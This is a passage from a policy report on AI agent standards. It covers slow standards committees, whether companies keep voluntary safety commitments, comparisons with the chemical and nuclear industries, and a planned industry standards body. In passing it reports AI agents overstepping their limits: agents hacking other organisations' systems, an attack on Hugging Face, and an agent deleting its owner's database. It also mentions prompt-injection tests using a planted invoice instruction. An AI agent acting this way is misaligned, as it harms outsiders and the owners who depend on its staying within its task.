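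Developers' knowledge is a good reason to have them on a committee, but not to let them write most of the text. Companies that rent agents know other things, such as which warnings their staff ignore and what their supplier refuses to disclose. This knowledge rarely reaches a committee because, for a company like the 80-person wholesaler discussed earlier, joining costs more than the company is likely to gain.

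### What has been tried to widen participation

The European Union funds four organisations, recognised in its law, to represent small businesses, consumers, environmental groups and workers in standards work. Together they receive an average of about €4.2 million a year in EU grants, of which €366,000 goes to ETUC, the trade unions' organisation. The grants cover standards of every kind, not only those for AI.

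These groups have gained some leadership roles. The small-business organisation leads the JTC 21 working group on risk and quality management, and ETUC leads a task group on inclusiveness. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) informs outsiders about the committee's work. In March 2025, JTC 21 published advice on good practice for its working groups.

But none of the four organisations can vote. ETUC told committee officers in January 2026 that its right to give a formal opinion had "limited teeth", according to slides from CEN-CENELEC (2026). It could try to influence votes through the national bodies, but it doesn't have an expert for each of the 34 member countries.

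Commenting on an open draft takes fewer resources than joining a standards committee. NIST has experimented with "zero drafts", early texts that it prepares with help from a wide range of people before a formal committee takes over. The AI Standards Hub has invited outsiders to comment on drafts and passed their comments on. Some civil-society interviewees told Roberts and Ziosi that anything short of full participation would not give them meaningful influence. They have a point, since a person who sends a comment isn't there when the working group discusses it.

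Outsiders also have trouble finding out what JTC 21 is doing. The public still had no access to its agendas, minutes or membership in April 2026, when the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, raised the issue in a letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. She was following up a complaint from Corporate Europe Observatory. The Commission had argued that releasing preparatory documents would harm CEN-CENELEC's commercial interests. In November she asked the Commission for more openness (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Publishing each expert's employer and clients would take little effort and would settle the argument about the consultants.

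Some of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees complained that wider participation had slowed the work further, because people who could attend only occasionally reopened questions that the group had almost settled. Steady funding for a few people to attend regularly would probably help more than adding a larger number of occasional participants.

### How many doublings fit into one standard?

ITU's estimate that a standard takes 18 to 36 months also comes from Roberts and Ziosi, who write that ISO standards take 18, 24 or 36 months. Those are the target schedules that ISO committees can choose from, and they exclude the ballot on the proposal and up to two years of preliminary study.

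METR measures agents by the length of the tasks they can complete half the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. In March 2025 METR estimated that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and its most recent data pointed to a doubling time of about four months. The number of doublings during a project is its duration divided by the doubling time.

| Length of the project | If task length doubles every seven months | If it doubles every four months |
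|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 2.6 doublings (tasks 6 times as long) | 4.5 doublings (23 times) |
| 24 months | 3.4 doublings (11 times) | 6 doublings (64 times) |
| 36 months | 5.1 doublings (35 times) | 9 doublings (512 times) |

At the faster rate, if agents could handle one-hour tasks at the start of a two-year project, they could handle 64-hour tasks by the time the standard came out. This is only a rough guide, because METR's tasks are mainly about software and the trend may not last. "Handle" here also means succeeding half the time, which isn't reliable enough for work such as paying invoices.

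Some requirements would still apply after such a change. For example, a company should keep records of what an agent did whether the task took an hour or a week. But a rule that a person must read every step might work for an agent that takes ten steps and fail for one that takes ten thousand. AISI had a similar problem when it relied on a judgement about internet access that it had made for weaker models.

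### The late European standards

In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN-CENELEC for standards on ten aspects of AI, including risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity. The standards were due by August 2025, according to Euronews (2025). In early 2026 the two bodies were aiming to finish by the end of that year, according to IAPP's *European Commission misses deadline for AI Act guidance on high-risk systems*. The law's deadlines have also moved back, by 16 months for some systems and 12 for others, according to Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026).

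| | Original date | Later date |
|---|---|---|
| Standards ready | August 2025 | End of 2026 (target) |
| Rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment | August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products | August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

By July 2026, 38 months after the request, CEN-CENELEC had published the quality-management standard, EN 18286. The standards on risk management, logging, human oversight and cybersecurity were still in development, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards office. Those four probably matter most for agents. A standard gains legal effect only after the Commission has reviewed and cited it.

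Adam Leon Smith, a standards expert who has followed the work closely, blames the delay on the complexity of the task, the standards bodies' limited resources, and legal requirements that no international standard covered. He also says agreement took time because JTC 21 is one of the largest and most diverse European standards committees in memory. In a later post for the AI Standards Hub, he described heated disputes about working methods and the rules for participation.

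Some of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees suspected large companies of deliberately delaying the work to keep it at ISO. They offered no proof, and the ordinary causes seem enough to explain the delay. But the delay helped companies that wanted more time. TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027* reports that when the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, its executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen said that standards and other support had to be ready first. A company that dislikes a law has less reason to help finish the standards quickly if the law is postponed until they are ready.

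### Faster procedures and what they give up

#### Skipping a stage

In October 2025 CEN-CENELEC decided to speed up the most delayed drafts. A small group would finish them, and if the public enquiry went well, there would be no final vote. Comments from the enquiry would be held for the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), which calls the measure exceptional and temporary. The law firm CMS reports that several committee members warned the measure could undermine consensus.

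The process puts small companies at a disadvantage. A large company with an expert in the drafting group can correct a mistake before the enquiry, but a small company often first sees the text during the enquiry, when its correction would come too late for the first edition.

ISO and IEC can also save most of the drafting time by letting an outside organisation write a specification and submit it for approval. But Roberts and Ziosi warn that the reduced scrutiny makes it easier for companies to shape the result in their own interests, and that even this route is slow compared with AI development.

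#### Guidance first, formal standard later

Much of the work on agents, including OWASP's list and the American practices of October 2026, already follows this route. Roberts and Ziosi would divide the work deliberately, with formal bodies keeping to the "trailing-edge" work mentioned earlier and faster groups, such as MLCommons and the government AI institutes, supplying the detailed tests. For instance, a formal standard could require a company to test its agents before release and refer to a separate document, updated every few months, for the tests to use.

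This would give up some of the safeguards of the formal process, since a consortium doesn't have to balance interests or answer every objection. Companies may also choose the least demanding guidance. Some of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees already felt overwhelmed by the number of documents. The two kinds of group would need to work closely together, but in 2025 the links between the formal bodies and the government institutes appeared weak.

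ISO tried to write internet standards in the 1980s and lost to newer, faster organisations such as the IETF. Leaving everything to the faster groups may work less well for agent safety. Internet companies needed common protocols for their products to work at all, but an agent can run without a safety standard, so companies have less reason to write a demanding one unless somebody outside pushes them.

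#### Frequent revision

A body can also publish early and correct the text often. Singapore's guide for agents reached version 1.5 four months after its first version. Frequent revision works well for advice, but each revision of a standard means new checks, new training and perhaps new contract terms. A large supplier can spread that work over thousands of customers, while a small company has to do it all for one agent. Contracts would also have to state which version applies.

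#### Stating outcomes

A standard could state the required result and leave the method open. For example, the rule "Payments go only to payees an authorised person has approved" would still make sense if agents became a thousand times more capable, but instructions for reviewing an agent's steps might not.

It is hard to prove that a company has achieved the outcome. Under the Commission's checklist, harmonised standards need reproducible tests and wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices. An auditor can quickly write such a test for a payment rule, but there is no agreed test for whether an agent "stays within its task". Small companies may also prefer detailed instructions, because they don't have staff who can design their own controls.

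Standards committees tend to write about processes rather than outcomes. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired JTC 21, told Corporate Europe Observatory that this can make an outcome harder to enforce. A supplier could follow every prescribed step and still sell an agent that pays the wrong people.

#### Changing the European rules

In October 2026 the Commission proposed clearer deadlines, wider use of outside specifications, and use of interim results before a standard is finished. It also proposed stronger duties to include small firms, civil society and academics. Together the measures would cut the average time to produce a European standard from six years to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). The European Parliament and the member states still have to agree. In four years, the length of tasks agents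 can complete would double about seven times at METR's slower rate and twelve times at the faster one, so the outside specifications and interim results may help more than the shorter average time.

### When a standard comes too early

Setting a standard too early can entrench poor practice, so speed isn't always an advantage. Once a standard is published, auditors learn it, customers put it in contracts and suppliers build products around it. Everyone who has paid for this work then has a reason to defend the standard, and the next regular review may be five years away. ISO's definition of risk, for example, came from general management standards, passed into one AI standard after another, and met serious resistance only when Europe needed it for a law.

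In 2024, a committee could have adopted a cautious-sounding rule that a person must approve every action an agent takes. A company could then have passed its audit even if its staff approved everything without reading it.

Waiting is also risky, however, because a popular product can spread poor practice and entrench it even without a committee's involvement. MCP's permission check, for example, was optional while thousands of developers were building on the protocol. If the formal bodies wait until agents stop changing, suppliers may already have settled the important questions.

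A sensible compromise is to start with the parts that change slowly. In July 2026, Portail Qualité listed 48 SC 42 projects in development, including ISO/IEC 24970 on logging and ISO/IEC 25870 on the data an AI incident report should contain. Both can be written without predicting what agents will be able to do in three years. A shared format would also make it easier to pool incident reports from different companies.

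## Do companies follow standards that nobody enforces?

Companies tend to follow the parts of a voluntary standard that are cheap, visible or good for business, and often leave out the rest. In the most detailed study of AI companies' promises, the average company had published evidence for about half of what it had promised. In the chemical industry, which has a longer record, members of voluntary programmes seem to have had fewer accidents than comparable companies, but they cut pollution more slowly. Nuclear power in the United States is a more encouraging case, although its operators also faced pressure from inspectors, an insurer and a regulator.

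### The promises to the White House

In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect them against theft and share information about risks. Eight more companies signed in September 2023, and Apple signed in July 2024. A company that broke its promise faced no penalty, and the White House accord of September 2026 has no penalty either.

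*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no questions drawn from the eight commitments. Two researchers scored each company separately and agreed on 76% of the answers. The whole team discussed the rest. The scores are based only on what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024.

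The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%, though Apple had had only five months to do anything. The scores on sharing information are the most relevant to standards bodies:

| What the company promised | Companies with public evidence, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Join or set up a forum for sharing information | 16 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Belong to a forum that shares information about risks | 7 |
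| Share information with governments | 2 |

All 16 companies got the first point just for belonging to NIST's consortium. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the last point, for agreements that let the government's AI institute test their models. So joining a forum was easy and was poor evidence that a company told anyone about a risk.

The companies did worst on protecting their models against theft, with an average score of 17%. (The paper also gives 22.9%, but the company scores it reports average 17%.) They did best on marking AI-generated sound and images, at 92%, partly because companies that produce neither got full credit. Excluding that commitment would lower the overall average to about 47%.

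A score of zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence of compliance. Only one of the eight commitments was about publishing information, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security measures secret, so actual compliance could be higher than 53%. It could also be lower, because Wang and colleagues gave credit for a constructive step even if the company also did something that worked against it. A company may also have kept a promise for reasons other than having made it. For example, all 16 companies published what their models can do, which also helps to advertise them.

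### The promises made in Seoul

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies each promised to publish a safety framework, a document that explains how they will assess and limit severe risks from their most advanced models. Four more companies joined later. The frameworks were due before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

Twelve of the 20 had done so by March 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR still counted twelve in December 2025. Williams and Freund also counted twelve in March 2026, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI. The deadline seems to have worked for the companies that meant to comply anyway, but nothing in the following year made the others comply.

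The six signatories that had published nothing were 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, Zhipu AI and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices. At least two of the six still lacked full frameworks in mid-2026. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) urged Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, to publish them.

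The signatories of the Seoul commitments agreed to publish safety frameworks, and they also made a harder promise not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below the limits they had set. A count of published frameworks can't show whether a company would keep that second promise when it became expensive.

### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

Anthropic published the first of these frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Under its "if-then" commitments, if a model reached a certain level of ability, for example in helping people to make biological weapons, Anthropic had to have stricter safeguards in place. Anthropic pledged to pause the model's development and release if the safeguards weren't ready. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, no longer contains that pledge.

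Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the change as a collective action problem. If one developer stops to work on safety while its rivals carry on, the rivals with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful developer loses its ability to do safety research. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive told TIME that they didn't think unilateral commitments made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

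Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in its announcement. Telling whether a model had reached a threshold was much harder than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests weren't strong enough to prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and by the time such trials finish, more powerful models are available. Anthropic also thought that no company could meet the strictest security requirements alone, and that governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped.

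The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, since admitting it would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. Any standard that a company applies to itself has this problem, and more expensive safeguards would make it worse.

#### How firm the old pledge was

The pledge was never as firm as many people believed. The first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened this exception, allowing Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protections. Williams and Freund point out that this made all the old commitments conditional in principle, though the exception was in a footnote and Anthropic did little to correct the impression that the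 pledge was binding.

In the new policy, Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could do two years' worth of AI progress in a year, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for its safety, in which case Anthropic would delay until it could match them. Both promises depend on what Anthropic knows about its competitors, and it acknowledges in the policy that it will often not know enough.

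In return, Anthropic promised to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and a list of safety goals that it will grade itself against. It kept its existing safeguards. But the goals are "not hard commitments", and outside experts must review a risk report only if it covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version.

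#### The critics

Williams and Freund at first reacted negatively to the change. A pause would have shown governments and competitors that Anthropic considered the danger serious. A report that describes the risk as too high will not have the same effect if the company releases the model anyway. They also note that if competition is the problem, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. They eventually accepted the change because they thought it was better for a company to be honest about its limits than to make a promise it wouldn't keep.

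Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, asks why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic can't. By July 2026 the Future of Life Institute listed Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta as having weakened or dropped their pledges to pause. This suggests that the pledges were fragile for a shared reason, as Anthropic's argument about competition would predict. It doesn't prove that the others copied Anthropic. OpenAI, for instance, had already added a clause about competitors to its own framework in April 2025.

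Even Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version and defends it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* as better than the old one, doesn't think either version could keep risks low on a voluntary basis.

Anthropic did pause some training about six months later, after its agents had broken into other organisations' systems (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). So a company can pause without having promised to. But a pledge is meant to bind a company when stopping is against its interests, and after an embarrassing public incident, a limited pause that the company designs itself may be in its interests.

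### What the Future of Life Institute's index measures

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, grades AI companies about twice a year. For its July 2026 edition, it collected evidence on nine companies across 37 indicators, such as outside testing before release and protection for whistleblowers. Seven independent experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best, and the institute averaged the grades.

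| Company | Overall grade | Grade for its safety framework | Signed the Seoul commitments? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | C+ | B- | Yes |
| **OpenAI** | C | C+ | Yes |
| **Google DeepMind** | C | C | Yes |
| **Meta** | D+ | C- | Yes |
| **Z.ai** | D- | D- | Yes |
| **Alibaba Cloud** | D- | D- | No |
| **xAI** | F | D | Yes |
| **DeepSeek** | F | F | No |
| **Mistral** | F | F | Yes |

The four highest-ranked companies had all signed in Seoul, but so had Mistral, which ranked last. Readers can therefore infer little about a company from its signature alone.

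The grades are expert opinions rather than measurements. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't see how much the experts disagreed. Most of the evidence comes from the companies' own publications, which the institute can't verify. Only five of the nine companies answered the institute's questionnaire. A secretive company with good practices could therefore get a worse grade than an open one with mediocre practices.

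The institute isn't neutral either. Of its ten indicators for information sharing, one is whether a company answered the institute's questionnaire, and another is whether it endorsed a 2025 statement the institute organised, which called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. Few companies, however careful, would endorse such a statement.

Comparisons with earlier editions also need some caution because the institute added one expert and two indicators, on safety incidents and military use. OpenAI's fall from C+ to C could reflect these changes as well as its conduct. The evidence ends on 3 June 2026, so the grades don't cover the attack on Hugging Face and the other incidents of that summer.

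Despite these limits, the experts made specific, useful criticisms of the frameworks. They found that some lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who makes decisions. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) treats the index as a sign that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have replaced it with anything durable.

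### What surveys of other companies can tell

Most companies that use agents never signed the White House or Seoul commitments. Evidence about these companies usually comes from surveys, which show that more organisations are adopting policies on responsible AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes this growth, but also uneven progress that isn't keeping up with deployment.

Survey figures on the use of particular standards are hard to interpret. Companies can be certified to ISO/IEC 42001, so in principle people can count those that are, but a certificate may cover only one product or office. NIST doesn't certify companies against its risk management framework. A manager who tells a survey that the company "uses" the framework may mean that a team rebuilt its approval process around it, or only that someone has read it. The people who answer such surveys often work in compliance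 and may know more about the company's policies than about what its agents can do.

Researchers would learn more from a survey by asking companies what share of their agents can make a payment or delete data without a person's approval, and repeating the question a year later.

### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

In December 1984 gas leaked from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. The chemical industry's reputation was already poor, and companies feared strict new laws. Canadian producers started a voluntary programme called Responsible Care in 1985, and the American trade association adopted it in 1988. Members had to follow codes on subjects such as pollution, accident prevention and dealing with neighbours. But they assessed their own progress, and in the early years no outsider had to check it.

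In their 2000 paper *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested whether the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme worked. American factories have to report their toxic emissions to the government, which publishes the figures. They used the reports for 1987 to 1996, gave more weight to more poisonous chemicals, and compared each factory with others of its size and type. Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members. After the programme began, members also improved more slowly than non-members. The trade association that ran the programme hadn't expelled any member for failing to follow its codes.

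Two later papers, published in 2013 by the economists Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger, had different results. Both covered 1988 to 2001 and tried to correct statistically for companies having chosen whether to join. In the paper on pollution, members' plants released about 16% more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than comparable plants owned by non-members. The average plant was cutting its pollution by about 4% a year, so members were roughly four years behind.

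In the paper on accidents, membership reduced accidents by about three per 100 plants a year, or roughly 70%. Accidents are rare, so this estimate is probably less certain than the pollution estimate, but the reduction is large enough to take seriously.

The same programme probably reduced explosions but left pollution worse because of who is harmed. An explosion destroys the company's own plant, stops production and may kill its workers, so advice on preventing one is worth following even if nobody checks. Pollution mostly harms other people, so a company that cuts it pays the whole cost and gets little of the benefit.

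### Why members may not follow their own standard

#### Free riding

The same reasoning applies to controls on AI agents. Suppose a control costs a company $1 million a year and prevents $3 million of harm a year. If all of the harm would fall on the company, because its agent might delete its own records or pay the wrong supplier, the company gains $2 million a year from the control. If 90% of the harm would fall on outsiders, the control prevents only $300,000 of harm to the company, which ends up $700,000 worse off unless a court or a customer would make it pay for the harm to outsiders. Society would gain from the control in both cases.

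Voluntary standards are therefore likely to work better for an agent's mistakes inside a company, such as the PocketOS agent's deletion of its owner's database, than for what an agent does to outsiders. OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face was largely a case of harm to outsiders.

A shared reputation creates a similar problem. If customers trust every member of an industry body, each member benefits from the others' good conduct whether or not it behaves well. A member that behaves badly also damages the others' reputation, so they have a reason to watch it, but they can do so only if its conduct is visible to them.

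#### Joining for reputation

A company with a bad record may have the most to gain from joining if outsiders can't tell good members from bad ones. This may explain why heavier polluters were more likely to belong to Responsible Care. In 2003 Lenox and Jennifer Nash compared four industry programmes and found signs that cleaner companies were the ones more likely to join a forestry programme that could expel members.

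AI suppliers have the same incentive. A supplier can put a safety consortium's logo on its website the day it joins, while better monitoring of its agents might take a year and never appear in its advertising.

#### Selection

Simply comparing members with non-members can't show whether membership improves compliance, because the two groups usually differed before anyone joined. In the White House study, the six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74% and the other ten companies 41%. But the members are mostly very large companies with staff to write safety reports, and several already published a lot before the Forum existed. Wang and colleagues also found that the companies that signed the commitments first scored higher than the second group, 69% against 45%, and suspected that the first group's existing practices fitted the commitments better.

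Selection worked the other way round in the chemical industry, where the worse performers joined. So a standards body can look more or less effective than it is because of which companies join. To measure the effect of membership, researchers would have to follow companies before and after they joined and compare them with similar companies that stayed out. Even then, a company might join just as it was about to change for some other reason.

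### The nuclear operators' institute

The American nuclear industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, the year of the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. Every company that runs a nuclear power plant in the United States belongs to INPO. Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about the institute *Hostages of Each Other* because the operators believed that another serious accident at any one plant could close all of them.

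INPO checks its members much more than Responsible Care did. About every two years, a team of INPO staff and experienced people from other operators spends a couple of weeks at a plant. They watch control room work, look at maintenance and interview staff. INPO then grades the plant and discusses the result with the company's chief executive. The reports stay confidential, but chief executives have learned each other's grades at the institute's annual meeting, which can be very uncomfortable for those whose plants are badly run.

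Unlike the financial self-regulator FINRA, INPO can't fine its members, but a bad grade can cost them money. The operators jointly own an insurance company that requires INPO membership and considers INPO's evaluations when it sets premiums. INPO also has the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a government agency that can close a plant.

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how much INPO's influence depended on the regulator. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years without much success. In March 1987 the Commission shut the plant down after learning that control-room staff had slept on duty. INPO's president then wrote to the company's board that its recovery plans were inadequate, and the top executives left soon afterwards.

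American nuclear plants had far fewer emergency shutdowns and serious events by the 1990s than in the early 1980s. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) probably contributed, but nobody can say how much, because every operator joined and there are no non-members to compare. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and operators gained experience.

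### How far the comparison with AI goes

AI developers resemble the chemical companies after Bhopal in having a reputation to protect and laws they would like to influence. They also resemble the nuclear operators, because there are few of them and they could all suffer from one company's disaster. But several differences make it risky to predict the results of AI standards from either case.

King and Lenox could do their study because a law required factories to report their emissions. No law makes companies publish a comparable figure for AI agents, such as unauthorised actions per million tasks. Researchers therefore can't yet repeat the study for AI, and a company that ignores a standard is less likely to be found out.

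AI developers also face much more competition. In INPO's early years, most American electricity companies were regional monopolies with regulated prices. They didn't take each other's customers, so they could share embarrassing information, and they could often pass the cost of safety on to consumers. An AI developer that delays a model for three months may lose customers to a rival, the situation Anthropic described when it dropped its pledge. Chemical companies compete too, so Responsible Care is the closer comparison in this respect.

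Nuclear inspectors worked with a technology that changed slowly, so someone who had run a reactor for twenty years knew what a well-run control room looked like. Nobody has that much experience with AI agents, which change so quickly that an inspector's checklist may be out of date by the next visit.

The industries also differ in how many organizations can cause harm. INPO deals with a few dozen sites. Peer inspection might be practical for the handful of developers that train the most capable models, but many thousands of companies give agents access to e-mail, payments and databases, and no institute could visit them all every two years. Responsible Care is again the better guide for those companies, and its record on harm to outsiders is discouraging.

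### Changing a document or changing an agent

A company can adopt a standard without changing anything about its agents. The small wholesaler with the invoice agent could go through four steps:

| Step | What happens at the wholesaler |
|---|---|
| **Adopt** | The directors approve a policy based on a published standard |
| **Make a rule** | The policy requires a person to approve every new payee |
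| **Build a control** | The payment system blocks any payee that nobody has approved |
| **Check it** | A test invoice with a planted instruction fails to get a payment through |

The first two steps do not change what the agent can do. Only the third limits its actions, and only the fourth shows that the change works. Most figures on AI compliance, including the count of Seoul frameworks and the adoption surveys, concern the first two steps.

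The Future of Life Institute's experts found this gap at the largest developers as well. xAI, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a written safety framework, but it may not stop a release. xAI's framework has thresholds for dangerous abilities, but no procedure connects a breach with the decision to release a model. OpenAI's leadership can override the group that advises it on safety. At Google DeepMind, it is unclear which internal body could stop a release if the executives wanted to go ahead.

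Voluntary rules can lead companies to build safeguards. Anthropic credits its earlier safety policy with pushing it to develop filters that block requests and answers about chemical and biological weapons. The policy required these filters before Anthropic could release more capable models, and the company switched them on in May 2025. The requirement was specific enough for engineers to build to, and Anthropic says the cost was reasonable.

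The same episode shows that a company can narrow a standard it wrote itself without any outside body's agreement. On 14 May 2025, the month it activated the safeguards, Anthropic changed the accompanying security standard so that the company no longer had to protect its models against sophisticated insiders. Its argument, which may well be right, was that only a few employees could steal a model and that the risk in question came mainly from large numbers of outside users.

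A company that rents an agent can ask its supplier what the agent can no longer do now that the supplier has adopted the standard. A supplier that has built a control should be able to demonstrate it on a test account in a few minutes.

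## What could make companies comply?

Companies are most likely to follow a standard if ignoring it could lose them a customer, their insurance, a court case or access to a market. A standards body can rarely impose these losses itself. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning a body modelled on FINRA, which polices American stockbrokers, but the plan as reported lacks the legal backing that makes brokers obey FINRA. New American state laws do impose legal duties, but mainly on the largest developers. Companies that only use agents will probably feel more pressure from contracts, insurers and negligence law.

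### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

OpenAI confirmed on 15 September 2026 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by early 2027. The body's provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA.

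The companies originally wanted federal oversight. In July the Trump administration was considering an independent AI regulator that would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the idea stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. Li (2026), writing for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, attributes the failure to opposition from the heads of Meta and Nvidia, and adds that the White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first. All of this comes from anonymous sources.

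According to Li, SAFA would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting incidents, and approve auditors. It would also define how developers should carry out their existing voluntary promises, which could be valuable because vague promises are hard to check. The working group had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself, how it would divide that work with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, since renamed CAISSI), or who could join. The group expected to leave Meta and many open-source developers out of the first round of assessments.

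SAFA doesn't seem to have started by early December. One news aggregator reported that it had launched, but no announcement from the three companies appears to support this. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026), published on 2 December, still lists a FINRA for AI among the ideas people have suggested.

### Where FINRA gets its power

FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, is a private organisation that brokers fund through fees. Federal law requires almost every firm that trades securities for the American public to belong to it. FINRA writes rules, inspects its members, and can fine, suspend or expel a firm that breaks them. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points out that a FINRA decision can effectively put a firm out of the securities business.

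The SEC supervises FINRA by reviewing its rules and hearing appeals from members that FINRA has punished. A member that loses there can appeal to a federal court. FINRA also enforces securities laws that Congress passed, so its members can't remove those requirements just by changing their own standard.

| | FINRA | SAFA, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| **Membership** | Compulsory for almost all brokers that serve the public | Undecided, and no law requires it |
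| **Sanctions** | Fines, suspension and expulsion | Not set out |
| **Public supervision** | The SEC | None |
| **What it enforces** | Federal law and its own rules | Its own standards |

Expulsion is a weak threat when membership is voluntary. If SAFA expelled a developer for releasing an untested model, the developer could still sell the model the next day. It would suffer some embarrassment and perhaps lose a few customers.

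SAFA could create stronger sanctions by contract. For example, each member could deposit $100 million and agree to forfeit it if an independent panel found a serious violation. The contract would have to bind members for several years, because otherwise a company could resign as soon as it expected to lose the money. Nothing in the reports suggests that the three companies are considering this.

Even FINRA's powers don't guarantee good results. Bernard Madoff's brokerage belonged to FINRA and its predecessor for decades, and neither they nor the SEC stopped his fraud. Ramzanali and Lenhart cite the campaign group Better Markets, which found little evidence that FINRA polices brokers adequately and expects an AI version without a public agency behind it to be even weaker. In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, Steele (2026),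 a former Treasury official, accepts a narrow role for such bodies but argues that they should not replace public oversight. The experience of the nuclear operators' institute, INPO, which also had a regulator behind it, supports his view.

### Proposals with more force

The idea behind SAFA came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, but his proposal went further. His *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published in July, proposes that developers at first volunteer their most capable models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. This would supply the missing threat, because a developer that refused would lose the American market.

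Hassabis would have the body set benchmark scores that define a "frontier" model and update its tests perhaps every three months. It could test agents for attempts to bypass safeguards and signs of deception. The body would initially develop its tests with the developers, but later write its own in secret so that nobody could train a model to pass them. It could also coordinate a slowdown if the danger became serious enough. Models below the threshold would be exempt, so the scheme would cover few of the companies that use agents.

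Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, prefers a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation, which could block releases from the day it opens, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). This would avoid a voluntary phase in which the most reckless developer could decline to take part. But the tests the agency would rely on are still immature, so early on it could block safe products or allow dangerous ones.

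Either scheme needs a public agency with suitable powers and expertise. The SEC is the only federal agency with explicit statutory authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations and oversee them (Fortune, 2026), but its experience is in finance. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, suggests building a supervisor around CAISI. The proposal would separate CAISI's testing of frontier models from NIST, which isn't a regulator, and have standards developed elsewhere.

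There is also a constitutional problem. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a group that favours limited government, objects that FINRA enforces federal law although its officials are not appointed as the Constitution requires for government officers. Federal courts have accepted FINRA largely because the SEC supervises it. A purely voluntary SAFA would mostly avoid this objection because it would exercise no government power, but companies could ignore it for the same reason. The Cato Institute (2026) sees some appeal in independent technical organisations that write and update tests, with a public backstop.

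### Who should pay, and who should judge?

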